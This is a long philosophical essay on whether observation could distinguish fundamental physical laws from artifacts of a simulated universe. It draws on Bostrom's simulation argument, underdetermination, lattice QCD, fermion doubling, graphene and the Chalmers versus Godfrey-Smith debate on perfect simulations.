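# Fundamental Laws or Features of a Simulation: The Underdetermination Problem

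## The question, the simulation hypothesis and underdetermination

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that a computation run in another world produces the world we observe. Philosophers usually discuss it as a puzzle about knowledge, or ask how probable it is. It also raises a problem in the foundations of physics. If a computer produces our world, some of the laws that physicists consider fundamental may hold only because of how someone wrote the program or the machine it runs on. The underdetermination problem is whether any observation could distinguish such laws from ones that don't depend on a program or machine.

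Suppose physicists' experiments show no structure finer than a certain length, and every theory that works treats that length as a minimum. The physicists might conclude that the minimum is a basic fact about space, but it might instead be the grid spacing of a computer simulation. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology other than our own, a simulation would probably run on a discrete grid, which would impose a minimum length on the simulated universe. The review also lists rounding errors in the execution of physical laws as a possible trace of a computer running such a simulation.

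However, physicists have reasons to expect a smallest length that do not depend on the universe being a simulation. Seeing detail of a given size requires light of that wavelength or shorter. Light of shorter wavelengths carries more energy, and energy gravitates, so past a certain point the light disturbs the distances being measured. *Physics on Smallest Scales* (2012), an introduction to the subject, places the expected limit at the Planck scale, the one length that comes from combining the constants of gravity (G), quantum mechanics (ħ) and special relativity (c). It equals √(ħG/c³), or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. The arguments in *Quantum gravity and minimum length* rest on three familiar premises: the uncertainty principle, the finite and constant speed of light, and the equivalence principle, by which gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. As of 2012, collider searches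 had probed down to about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, so the limit could lie anywhere in the roughly sixteen orders of magnitude between that length and the Planck length.

A limit on resolution differs from a grid of points, which may leave traces that a mere limit does not. But discovering only that there is a smallest length would not show whether that length is fundamental or a product of a simulation. The same doubt can arise about any feature that physics treats as basic. The feature may be a fundamental law, one that does not hold because of any further laws. Or it may hold because of the implementation, meaning the program, numerical method and hardware by which a computer in a host world produces ours. The question is whether people inside the world could make any observation that would differ between the two cases.

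### Bostrom's argument

Much of the interest in the simulation hypothesis goes back to an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) restates its conclusion that at least one of three propositions is true: (1) the human species is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage of technological maturity; (2) a civilization that does reach that stage will almost certainly not run many simulations of its evolutionary past; or (3) we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Suppose, for illustration, that one civilization in a thousand matures and runs such simulations, that it runs a million of them, and that each contains about as many people as an original history. Simulated people then outnumber unsimulated ones by a thousand to one. If nobody can tell from the inside which group they belong to, Bostrom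 argues, each of them should bet on being simulated. Avoiding that bet requires the share of civilizations that run simulations, or the number of simulations they run, to be very small, and the first two propositions cover these cases.

The argument supports the three-way disjunction but does not by itself support the simulation hypothesis. A reader who thinks that technological civilizations nearly always destroy themselves can accept every step and still conclude that we are probably not simulated. Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" without giving a number, and sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three propositions. Summaries often leave out the disjunction. *The Search for Technosignatures* presents the argument in its main text as showing that any conscious being is far more likely to be simulated than not, and mentions the other two possibilities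 only in a footnote.

### Underdetermination

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence does not settle which of several hypotheses to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with an example in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. From the total alone, we can rule out six oranges, which would have cost $12, but we can't tell whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. More evidence could help. If the bag holds eight pieces of fruit, the shopper bought two oranges and six apples.

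In science the difficulty takes two forms. One arises when a prediction fails. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science writing at the turn of the twentieth century, pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with others, such as hypotheses about the instruments and the surroundings. A failed prediction therefore shows that at least one of these hypotheses is wrong, but not which. Duhem's example was Foucault's measurement of the speed of light. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault found that light travels faster in air. Duhem held that this result showed an error in the particle theory's system of assumptions without showing which assumption was wrong. A physicist could have kept the particles and changed the account of how water acts on them.

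Astronomers have faced the same choice with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. W. V. O. Quine, an American philosopher of the mid-twentieth century, extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He pictured our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, and held that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of the others. Larry Laudan objected that Quine had shown only that people can rescue any belief this way, not that it is always reasonable to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia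 of Philosophy finds this objection too quick, since for Quine the standards of reasonableness are also part of the web and open to revision.

Duhem's point applies to the simulation hypothesis, which on its own predicts almost nothing. Someone who wants to test it has to add an assumption about the implementation, such as that the program uses an evenly spaced grid. If the expected traces don't appear, the tester can reject either the simulation hypothesis or the assumption about the grid.

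The other form of underdetermination arises when rival theories fit the same evidence, even if no prediction has failed. Any finite set of points on a graph lies on infinitely many curves, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. Real theories are rarely as easy to produce as curves, but some do have exact rivals. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen used a case that Newton had recognised. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moves at a constant speed in some direction. The two versions are empirically equivalent, which means that they agree about every possible observation.

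Underdetermination of this sort may be transient or permanent. In the early 1950s cosmologists could not decide between the Big Bang and the Steady State theory, which held that the universe expands but looks the same at all times. Ferreira, Wolf and Read (2025), in *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology*, describe the evidence that settled the question. By the mid-1960s astronomers had counts of distant radio sources that fitted a changing universe, had found relic radiation at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, close to earlier predictions, and had measured more helium than stars alone could have produced. The Steady State theory did not survive this evidence, so the underdetermination was transient.

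That solution is not available for Newton's drifting universe, and the theory of spacetime contains a more serious case. According to a theorem in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (2026), for any spacetime that meets some mild conditions, there is another with a different overall structure that contains an exact copy of everything any observer in the first could have seen up to any given moment. Induction offers little help, because physicists generalise using laws, and most laws concern local properties, which the two spacetimes share.

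Calling a tie between two theories permanent is still somewhat risky. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories which agree about everything observable today may later differ in their observable predictions, since new instruments extend what people can observe and the background assumptions behind predictions change. They concluded that anyone who claims a permanent tie must establish it case by case. Defenders of permanent underdetermination usually answer by comparing whole systems of the world, which already include the background assumptions, so no outside assumptions are left to change. A simulated world and its unsimulated counterpart seem natural candidates for such a comparison.

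### Neighbouring questions

The problem about laws is different from the question of whether we are probably simulated. Bostrom's argument, if it works, determines how confident a person should be in a disjunction about civilizations and computers, but it doesn't address particular features of physics. Someone could be nearly certain of living in a simulation and still have no idea whether the smallest length comes from the program's grid or from a law that the programmers copied from their own world. The two questions are still related, because a person who gave the simulation hypothesis zero credence would have no host world to consider.

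The question can also be confused with the old doubt about whether the external world is an illusion. Descartes imagined a demon that produces all our experiences even though no rocks or trees exist. André Kukla used a similar idea to generate underdetermination for any scientific theory. The theory's rival is the hypothesis that powerful beings manipulate our experience so that the theory appears true. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford replied that such rivals only repeat Descartes's doubt. He argued that they threaten the belief that there is a table in the room as much as the belief in electrons, so they create no special problem for science.

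If the simulation hypothesis were no more than that, Stanford's reply would remove much of the interest of the present problem. David Chalmers, the philosopher who has written most fully on the metaphysics of simulation, thinks it is a claim about what the world is ultimately made of. *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* argues that it is not a sceptical hypothesis, because in a perfect simulation most of our beliefs are true. *The Simulation Hypothesis* distinguishes the thesis that the objects around us are real even if we are in a simulation from the thesis that we cannot know we are not in one, which readers tend to confuse. In a 2022 Nautilus interview, *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers compares the hypothesis to quantum mechanics, which also left tables and chairs in place while overturning ideas about what lies beneath them.

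On that view, the doubt about laws is much narrower than Descartes's. A physicist can be sure that nothing travels faster than light but unsure whether anything further explains why. The doubt would also survive if Chalmers were wrong about the reality of simulated tables, because the regularities physicists measure would still hold across experiments, and one could still ask what makes them hold.

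### Perfect and imperfect simulations

Whether observation can help depends largely on the kind of simulation. *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, a Nautilus excerpt from Chalmers's book *Reality+* (2022), distinguishes perfect simulations, which reproduce all the laws of physics faithfully, from imperfect ones, which allow approximations and exceptions. Chalmers suggests in the interview that if we lived in an imperfect simulation, physicists might find that the laws hold only approximately, and this could count as evidence. A perfect simulation would provide no such evidence. Light from a simulated forest would reach the eye just as light from an ordinary forest does, and any evidence against being simulated could itself be part of the simulation.

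We could, however, get evidence for the simulation hypothesis. Simulators could reveal themselves by turning the Sydney Harbour Bridge upside down in mid-air, one of Chalmers's examples, or by displaying the source code. Chalmers would probably find this convincing, but it would not be proof, since wizards in an unsimulated magical world might do the same. A simulation is also no longer perfect once its simulators interfere in this way.

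Because the problem concerns observation, a simulation counts as perfect here if its inhabitants could make exactly the observations they would make in the corresponding unsimulated world. This definition is slightly broader than Chalmers's, and the difference matters for the kind of simulation Bostrom considers most likely. He expects simulators to leave out most microscopic and distant details, fill them in when somebody looks, and repair any errors, if necessary by editing the memories of those who noticed them. Such a simulation would not compute all of physics, but if its repairs never failed, its inhabitants would be no better able to detect it than the inhabitants of a simulation that computed every particle.

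In an imperfect simulation, some possible observation differs from what the unsimulated counterpart would show, but physicists inside the simulation may not be able to tell that it differs. Suppose they measure a smallest length. The programmers may have set out to reproduce a world with continuous space and used a grid because their computer was finite. The smallest length would then be a departure from their target, the system that the simulation is meant to reproduce. Or the target itself may have had a smallest length, which the programmers reproduced exactly. The physicists could measure the same number in both cases, and they have no copy of the target to check it against.

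## What makes a law fundamental and what makes a feature an artifact

The Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and all other cells die or stay dead. Everything that happens on the grid follows from this rule and the starting pattern, and nothing on the grid explains the rule. But when the game runs on a computer, the rule holds because someone wrote it into the program and the electrons in the chip obey the laws of physics.

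The rule is an internally basic law of the game's world, meaning that no deeper law in that world explains it. It is not fundamental, because it depends on the laws of the host world, which here is ours. So a law can be internally basic without being fundamental, although every fundamental law is internally basic.

A law's content does not determine whether it is fundamental. Simulators might copy a law that is fundamental in their world into ours. The equation would be the same, but in our world it would hold because of their program and the physics of their computer, so here the law would be only internally basic.

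### Conditions on a fundamental theory

Physicists do not consider any of their current theories fundamental, and in *When do we stop digging?* (2018), the philosopher of physics Karen Crowther asks why. For example, the mass of the Higgs particle in the standard model of particle physics seems to need very fine adjustment, and general relativity breaks down inside black holes. Crowther uses such problems to derive nine conditions that a fundamental theory has to meet.

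| Condition | What it requires | Could an inhabitant of a simulation check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Validity at all energies ("UV completeness") | Predictions at every energy, however high | On paper, yes. By experiment, only up to the highest energy within reach |
| Non-perturbative | Exact solutions, without reliance on approximations | Yes, on paper |
| Natural | No sensitive dependence on the exact values of high-energy parameters | Yes, given the theory and its measured parameters |
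| Unified | A common origin for all phenomena | Yes, on paper |
| Single | One theory, not a patchwork of several | Yes, on paper |
| Internally consistent | Well-defined mathematics without troublesome infinities | Yes, on paper |
| Level comprehensive | No gaps or overlaps in the description of the most basic level | Only for the phenomena they have discovered |
| Background independent | No fixed structures that someone has to put in by hand | Yes, on paper |
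| Definite | An account of how measurements come to have definite results | Yes, on paper |

Most of these conditions concern the theory itself, so an inhabitant could check them without doing experiments. Validity at all energies is harder to check, because a theory may give predictions at every energy and still be wrong at energies that nobody has reached. Crowther points out that only data from all energies could exclude this. Newton's laws of motion give sensible answers for objects of any size and speed, but the answers are wrong for atoms and for anything moving close to the speed of light.

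More experiments would not help to rule out a simulation, because none of the nine conditions concerns anything outside the world that the theory describes. A theory that meets all nine in an unsimulated world also meets them in a perfect simulation of that world. Crowther argues that physicists may treat a theory that meets all the conditions as fundamental unless they have evidence to the contrary, and that the burden of proof then falls on anyone who thinks there is something beyond it. This seems reasonable for a physicist deciding whether to keep looking for smaller constituents of matter. But someone persuaded by Bostrom's argument would have a reason to suspect further laws even if the theory had no gaps. At most, meeting the conditions gives physicists good grounds to think that a law is internally basic.

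In a simulation on a grid, a theory might even meet one of the conditions, validity at all energies, because of the implementation. A grid cannot distinctly represent waves shorter than two grid spacings, so each particle has a highest possible energy, and a theory that works up to that energy is valid at all the energies there are. Crowther and Linnemann (2017), in *Renormalizability, fundamentality and a final theory*, include such a cutoff among the ways a theory can be valid at all energies. They add that it violates Lorentz invariance, the symmetry of special relativity by which the laws are the same in all directions and for all uniformly moving observers, since the grid is uniform only in one frame of reference. A regular grid is also a fixed structure that the theorist has to assume, so the theory would not be background independent. Physicists in such a world would have grounds to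 look for something deeper, and it would exist, but in the host world.

### Are the regularities of a simulated world laws?

Philosophers disagree about what a law of nature is. On the governing view, which David Armstrong and Tim Maudlin have defended in different forms, laws produce events or constrain them. On the best-system view, which David Lewis developed from ideas of John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey, laws are the general statements in the best summary of everything that happens, meaning the one that best balances simplicity and information. Laws in this sense do not make anything happen. Philosophers call this view Humean, after David Hume, who denied that we ever observe a necessary connection between events.

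If laws govern events, then the host world's laws govern the events in a simulation. A simulated planet follows an ellipse because the states of a machine change in a certain order, and the simulated law of gravity is a consequence of the program and the laws that govern the machine. Similarly, amber reliably follows green at a traffic light, but this depends on the wiring. A defender of the governing view could answer that the program itself governs simulated events, which would make the regularities laws, though derivative rather than fundamental ones.

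On the best-system view, whether a regularity is a law depends on which facts the best summary has to cover. If it covers only what happens inside the simulation, the simulated law of gravity probably belongs in it and is therefore a genuine law. If the summary also covers the host world, the same regularity describes only the contents of one machine. Including it would complicate the summary and add little to what the host world's laws and a description of the program already imply. The programmers' intentions don't matter on this view. If the grid affects how particles move in a regular way, that regularity has as good a claim to be a law of the simulated world as one the programmers intended.

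Neither view gives the inhabitants anything new to observe. They can summarise the facts of their world without knowing whether there are other facts to include, and they can learn how events unfold without learning what produces them. In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the Crisis of Epistemological Certainty*, Carr describes physical laws as operational parameters of a program and draws the more drastic conclusion that scientists can no longer rely on replication, since programmers could change those parameters. But the simulation hypothesis does not imply that anyone changes the program, and a parameter that stays the same supports predictions as well as a fundamental constant does.

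### Three origins of a simulated regularity

Programmers may have copied a regularity from the host world or chosen it freely. It may also be an artifact, a feature that comes from the implementation and not from the target. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) provides an example of each. The paper considers the possibility that our descendants will extend today's simulations of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, to cells, people and beyond. The strong force in such a simulation would be a copy of the host world's. The paper also suggests that simulators might want to explore string theory, a proposed theory of all the forces that may allow around 10⁵⁰⁰ different solutions. Some properties of our particles would then depend on which solution the simulators had picked. The paper's example of an artifact is the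 cosmological constant, the small number that physicists use to describe the accelerating expansion of space. It might be a rounding error, if someone entered zero with too little precision.

The cosmological constant could just as well have one of the other origins. The host world may have the same constant, or the programmers may have wanted a universe whose expansion speeds up. Astronomers would measure the same value in each case.

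Programmers can also produce an artifact on purpose. *The Search for Technosignatures* suggests that shortcuts for saving computing resources might show up as quantum phenomena. These effects would count as artifacts because the programmers would have chosen the shortcuts as a means of reproducing the target, not as part of it.

### How scientists find artifacts in their own simulations

Physicists calculate many effects of the strong force by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, or lattice. This method is called lattice QCD, after quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force. The distance between neighbouring points is the lattice spacing, b. The *FLAG Review 2024*, an assessment of the field's results by a group of lattice physicists, describes how researchers control artifacts.

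The main method is to repeat a calculation at several lattice spacings and extrapolate to a spacing of zero. Suppose the artifact is proportional to the square of the spacing, and the calculation gives 1.040 at a spacing of 0.10 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres) and 1.010 at 0.05 femtometres. Halving the spacing should reduce the artifact to a quarter, so the value at zero spacing must be 1.000, with artifacts of 0.040 and 0.010 in the two results. A third spacing tests the assumption about proportionality. If it holds, the result at 0.075 femtometres should be 1.0225. The review's top rating for this step requires at least three spacings.

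Researchers also change the algorithm. There are many ways to put QCD on a lattice, each with its own artifacts, so an effect that appeared with only one of them would be suspect. According to the *FLAG Review 2024*, calculations that meet its standards agree in almost all cases, even when they use completely different lattice methods. Finally, researchers know the continuous equations they set out to solve, and they can check many of their results against measurements of real particles.

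The inhabitants of a simulation cannot do any of this directly. Their world has one lattice spacing, and they cannot run it again with another. They could build a computer that models a finer lattice, but the computer would still run on the old one. They also cannot replace the algorithm, and they have no independent statement of the target.

Physicists can, however, change the wavelength at which they probe. Many lattice artifacts depend on how the spacing compares with the wavelength. On a simple lattice with spacing b, a particle's momentum p enters the equations as sin(pb)/b, in units where the reduced Planck constant is 1. When pb is small, this is approximately p(1 − (pb)²/6), so doubling either b or p makes the relative deviation from p four times as large. Halving the wavelength doubles the momentum, so it would increase the deviation by the same factor as doubling the spacing. Beane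 and colleagues calculate that on a cubic lattice, the relation between energy and momentum is almost the same in all directions at wavelengths much longer than the spacing, but has only the symmetry of a cube at short wavelengths.

Such a probe might reveal a lattice but would not show whether the target also had one. The inhabitants also cannot change the algorithm, and they have no similar substitute for doing so.

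### Fermion doubling

Some artifacts remain even when physicists refine the lattice. The best-known example involves fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons and quarks. The simplest way of putting fermions on a lattice produces extra species of them.

Paul Dirac's equation for a fermion contains the rate at which the particle's wave changes from place to place. The obvious way to estimate this rate at a lattice point is to subtract the wave's value at the point to its left from the value at the point to its right, then divide by the distance between them, 2b. This leaves out the value at the middle point, so if a wave only changes sign from each point to the next (+, −, +, −), the two outer values are equal and the formula gives zero, as it would for a constant wave.

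In one dimension, a right-moving massless fermion has energy E = p, in units where the speed of light is 1. On the lattice, with spacing b, this becomes E = sin(pb)/b. Waves whose momenta differ by 2π/b have the same values at every lattice point, so only momenta between −π/b and π/b are distinct. The energy is zero at p = 0, as in the original theory, but also at p = π/b. For small k, the energy at p = π/b + k is approximately −k, which describes a second massless particle that moves to the left. *Hamiltonian Lattice Gauge Theories* (2025) explains that each dimension of the lattice contributes another factor of two. Four dimensions of space and time therefore give 16 species. *Lattice QCD Study of Anomalous Transport Phenomena in Strongly Interacting Matter* (2025) counts 15 of them as doublers, which are species absent from the original theory.

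Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that a cleverer formula cannot avoid the problem under fairly general conditions. In the version of the theorem that Baig, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bosonization versus the Nielsen-Ninomiya theorem*, review, there are four:

- The equations are the same at every point of the lattice.
- The direct influence of one point on another falls off at least exponentially with distance.
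- The equations have the standard form that keeps massless left-handed and right-handed particles separate. (Handedness is a matter of whether a particle's spin points against its motion or along it.)
- At long wavelengths, the equations reduce to Dirac's.

In one dimension, doublers arise because momentum on a lattice repeats, so a graph of energy against momentum must return to its starting value. If the graph is continuous and rises through zero at one point, it must fall back through zero at another, and this second crossing is the doubler.

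Physicists remove doublers by giving up one of the conditions. Kenneth Wilson's method adds a term proportional to (1 − cos(pb))/b, which acts like a mass that depends on momentum. It is zero at p = 0 and 2/b at p = π/b, so the doubler becomes heavier as the lattice becomes finer and stops affecting physics at ordinary energies. However, the term mixes left-handed and right-handed particles, so it is unsuitable for the weak nuclear force, which acts on the two differently.

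Refining the lattice would not have exposed the doublers, because the simple equations produce 16 species at a spacing of 0.1 femtometres and at any smaller spacing. Physicists recognise the doublers as artifacts because other lattice methods do not produce them and the target does not contain them. The inhabitants of a simulation cannot make either comparison. If their world ran on the simple equations, they would find 16 similar kinds of fermion and have no obvious reason to regard 15 of them as surplus. They would probably need momenta close to 1/b to discover how the species were related, because a particle would turn from one species into another as its momentum rose from 0 to π/b.

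*Lecture Notes on Normalizing Flows for Lattice Quantum Field Theories* (2025) describes doublers as purely artifacts of the lattice. *Flavoured Lattice Schwinger Model with Chiral Anomaly* (2026) stresses that they are a problem because some of the solutions are unphysical, not because there are more of them. Calling doublers artifacts suits particle physics, where the lattice is a tool for calculation, but some lattices are real.

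### Doubling in graphene

Graphene is a single layer of carbon atoms in a hexagonal pattern. Electrons hop from atom to atom, and at low energies they behave like massless fermions, though with a speed nearly 300 times lower than that of light. Creutz (2007), in *Four-dimensional graphene and chiral fermions*, derives the energy of these electrons as

E = ±K |1 + e^(−ip₁) + e^(ip₂)|,

where K sets the strength of the hopping and p₁ and p₂ are the components of momentum along two directions of the lattice. The energy is zero at exactly two points, where p₁ and p₂ both equal 2π/3 or both equal −2π/3. The electrons near each point form one copy of a massless fermion, and two copies is the smallest number that the theorem allows. Vafek and Vishwanath (2013), in *Dirac Fermions in Solids*, explain the even number geometrically. In two dimensions, massless fermions appear where two curves cross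 on a map of the possible momenta. Because the map repeats periodically, the curves cross an even number of times.

Both copies have measurable effects. In *Experimental Observation of Quantum Hall Effect and Berry's Phase in Graphene*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues cooled graphene to as little as 0.03 kelvin in a strong magnetic field and measured its Hall conductance, the current along the sample divided by the voltage across it. In units of e²/h, the square of the electron's charge divided by Planck's constant, the conductance had clear plateaus at 2 and 6 and the beginnings of one at 10. The plateaus are 4 units apart because each energy level holds four kinds of electron, with two spin directions in each of the two copies. With only one copy, they would be 2 units apart.

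The doubling that particle physicists treat as an artifact is therefore physically real in graphene, because graphene's lattice is made of atoms and is not an approximation of a world with only one copy of each particle.

If space turned out to be discrete, doublers would be physical there too. *Fermion Doubling in Loop Quantum Gravity* (2015) applies the theorem to a theory of that kind. Light doublers in such a theory would be a prediction about nature, and apparently a false one, since physicists have not found them. Whether a theory makes this prediction depends on its discrete structure. The theorem assumes a regular lattice, while causal dynamical triangulations, another approach, builds space-time from an irregular and changing one. According to *An inquiry into the Absence of Fermion Doubling* (2026), whether doublers arise in that approach is therefore still an open question.

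### Artifacts depend on a target

These cases suggest that part of the underdetermination problem is conceptual. An artifact comes from the implementation rather than the target, so a feature can be an artifact only relative to a target. The same equations can be used for more than one target. Creutz constructed a four-dimensional version of graphene that has exactly two species of fermion. For someone who wanted to simulate one species, the other would be an artifact. But nature has two very light quarks, the up and the down, and Creutz treats the two species as an advantage because they match this pair. The lattice equations are identical in both uses. Even a complete record of what happened inside a simulation would therefore not be enough to identify its artifacts without knowing what the simulators meant to reproduce.

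If a simulation has a definite target, such as the host world's own past, the problem is only a shortage of data, because the target is a fact about the host world that the inhabitants cannot reach. Other simulations have no definite target. People often run the Game of Life just to see what happens, and the designer of a video game may want objects to fall without ever having decided whether space should be continuous. In such a world, the question of whether the smallest length is an artifact may have no answer, even for someone who could visit the host world.

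The argument does not apply to whether a law is fundamental, because every law of a simulated world, whether or not the programmers intended it, depends on the host world's laws. If we learned that we were in a simulation, we would know that none of the laws it produces is fundamental, but we might still not know which are artifacts.

### Guessing the target from broken symmetries

Inhabitants might try to infer the target from symmetries that almost hold. Suppose physicists found that the laws were the same in all directions to one part in a trillion, and that the small differences had the symmetry of a cube and grew with the square of the momentum. A perfectly symmetric target simulated on a cubic lattice would explain both why the symmetry nearly held and how it failed. A target that was itself symmetric only to one part in a trillion would seem contrived. An archaeologist who finds a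 slightly uneven ring of stones uses the same reasoning to conclude that the builders meant to make a circle.

Graphene shows what is wrong with this inference. Its four kinds of electron are nearly symmetric because the effects that distinguish them are small, according to *From the Integer to the Fractional Quantum Hall Effect in Graphene* (2022). *Lattice-Induced Double-Valley Degeneracy Lifting in Graphene by a Magnetic Field* (2007) traces one such effect to the lattice, which slightly separates the energies of electrons in graphene's two valleys in a magnetic field. Physicists who could observe only these electrons might conclude that someone had tried to simulate four identical particles on too coarse a lattice. They would be right that there is a lattice, but no one was simulating anything. A slightly broken symmetry is good evidence of structure on a smaller scale, but weak evidence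 that the structure is meant to approximate something. Even the inference to a lattice is uncertain, since Beane and colleagues consider a failure of rotational symmetry a solid indicator of one but note that a background field with a preferred direction could also break the symmetry.

A better clue would be a deviation that someone seemed to have corrected. Lattice physicists can add a term to Wilson's equations that cancels the largest artifact, which is proportional to b, but leaves those proportional to b² and higher powers. If inhabitants found the higher-order deviations but none proportional to b, and no known symmetry explained the absence, they would have some reason to think that someone had aimed at a world without a lattice, because a crystal would produce such a cancellation only by coincidence. They would first have to rule out an undiscovered symmetry, which could remove the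 same deviation. The clue would also be missing if the simulators had used the method that takes the least computation, with no correction, as Beane and colleagues assume for early simulations.

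## Perfect simulations and the argument from empirical equivalence

Perfect simulations are the hardest case for anyone who hopes that observation could show a law to be fundamental. The argument that no observation could show this has three premises:

1. For any world that obeys laws, there could be a perfect simulation, whose inhabitants would make the same observations.
2. When two hypotheses predict the same observations, those observations support both equally.
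3. Nothing else could justify preferring one of the two.

The conclusion is that nobody can justifiably believe that our basic laws are fundamental.

This argument adapts a general one against believing scientific theories. Tulodziecki's *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025) sets out a version with the premises that every theory has rivals that contradict it but that no data could distinguish from it, and that only entailing the evidence counts in a theory's favour. The claim about evidence is split into premises 2 and 3 above because its two halves have different critics.

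Rival hypotheses have to contradict each other, and these two do so only about whether a host world's laws explain ours. Both include the law that nothing travels faster than light, for example. Worrall, in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, argues that theories with all the same observable consequences must also agree on many theoretical claims. A perfect simulation is an extreme example, since it shares all of its counterpart's physics. (Some philosophers conclude that such rivals are really one theory, which would leave no choice to make.) So the argument from empirical equivalence gives no reason to doubt the laws themselves. It also gives no reason to think that we are simulated, because if it works, it counts equally against believing that our laws depend on a host world.

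### Could any world have a perfect simulation?

Premise 1 is close to Chalmers's claim that any evidence against being simulated could itself be simulated. Besides a forest, he considers a cat, the loving behaviour of other people, and one's own hunger and pain in the Nautilus excerpt. Cats and people are biological systems, and Chalmers thinks a computer could probably simulate biological mechanisms. The reasoning extends to laboratory instruments because evidence reaches an observer through some physical process, and a simulation that reproduces the process also reproduces the evidence.

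The host world may need to be larger or more complex than ours. In the Nautilus interview, Chalmers doubts that a finite universe could simulate a copy of itself, but thinks that a universe with a trillion bits of complexity could simulate several universes with a billion bits each. Premise 1 allows for this because it does not require the host world to resemble ours, but it would be false if some lawful worlds had physics that no computer could compute.

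Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, objects to the idea of a perfect duplicate. Chalmers often starts from a simulated brain that reproduces every process that affects how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith asks how accurate its timing would have to be. If a process takes a millisecond longer than in the original, or two parallel processes fall slightly out of step, something has changed, if only a little. He concludes that there are only degrees of similarity, so the question of how much accuracy perfection requires is ill-posed.

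In reply, Chalmers points out that the simulation hypothesis requires only humanlike beings, not a perfect copy of any actual person. Brains are noisy, and any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) later than it did. A simulation accurate to within this noise would therefore behave as humans do. Chalmers grants that a truly perfect simulation would probably have to reproduce fundamental physics, and asks whether a computer could simulate continuous quantities with infinite precision.

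The reply works for Chalmers's question of whether we might be simulated, but it does not establish premise 1. Noise may hide small errors from neurons, but physicists have much more precise instruments, and premise 1 requires that no possible measurement would come out differently. Chalmers accepts this stricter standard in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, where he considers a bowl of ice that melts while nobody is watching. The simulators may need only a simple model of the water's temperature a day later. If someone records images for later analysis, the simulators need a much more detailed model, and to cover every possible observation they need to simulate the bowl in full detail.

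Under the definition of a perfect simulation used here, the answer to Godfrey-Smith's question is that the timing must be accurate enough for no possible observation inside the simulation to differ. The speed of the host's computer doesn't matter, because if it ran slowly or paused, the inhabitants' clocks and brains would slow or pause with everything else.

Infinite precision is a more serious problem. Suppose a simulation of a continuous world computes every quantity to 30 digits, and the inhabitants' best instruments measure 18. They can't detect the rounding, at least until errors accumulate, but instruments that measured 31 digits might reveal it. The simulators could have used 40 digits, but some possible measurement would expose the rounding at any fixed number of digits. The underdetermination would then be transient, even if it lasted longer than the inhabitants' civilization.

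There are ways around this. A computer can reproduce a discrete world such as the Game of Life exactly, without rounding. The simulators of a continuous world could add digits whenever the inhabitants built better instruments. Or the host world might contain machines that, unlike digital computers, handle continuous quantities exactly. Premise 1 is therefore secure for discrete worlds with computable rules, but for continuous ones it depends on what the host world contains. But the argument about our own laws needs only that our world could have a perfect simulation, and nobody knows whether our space and time are continuous.

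### Consciousness as a sign of not being simulated

Godfrey-Smith's main concern was consciousness. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) explains that he raised the point about timing to challenge a common argument that a computer could have experiences like ours, not to show that the simulation hypothesis requires perfect copies of people. The argument relies on the claim that a perfect simulation of a brain would behave exactly as the brain does.

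Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on physical details of the brain. He draws on a picture from the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, in which neurons send discrete electrical spikes, the brain also has slower, large-scale electrical oscillations, and each affects the other. If a neuron fires slightly later, it acts as part of a different group of neurons. A computer could represent these oscillations by writing numbers into memory, but Godfrey-Smith doubts that this would produce the oscillations themselves, or anything similar enough to support experience.

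If Godfrey-Smith is right, nobody who has experiences is a pure sim, Chalmers's term for a person whose brain is part of the simulation. The two hypotheses would then make different predictions, since only one would predict that we have experiences. But this evidence would never appear in a laboratory record, because simulated physicists without experiences would take the same readings, write the same papers and insist just as firmly that they were conscious.

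Chalmers answers that the parts of a computer affect one another, so a simulation can have the same pattern of causes and effects as a brain, not merely represent it. He also imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. It seems implausible that experience would fade or vanish partway through while the person went on behaving normally. Godfrey-Smith thinks behaviour would change, at first by a millisecond here or there, so there is no reason to assume experience would stay the same. Chalmers needs only that behaviour stays humanlike and that people don't report their experiences fading. They disagree about which features of a brain matter for experience, though Chalmers accepts that the biological view is a serious possibility.

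The equivalence argument can still work even if that view is correct. Chalmers also describes biosims, who have biological brains in the host world and receive all their sensory input from a simulation, like the hero of *The Matrix*. Their consciousness would be no mystery, but the laws they measured would still come from a program. Godfrey-Smith doubts that simulators could easily reproduce a skateboard crash or a lungful of smoke, since such experiences involve receptors all over the body, and he expects biosims to require too many resources to create in large numbers. These are good reasons to think that we are probably not biosims, but they don't refute premise 1, which requires only that such a simulation could exist.

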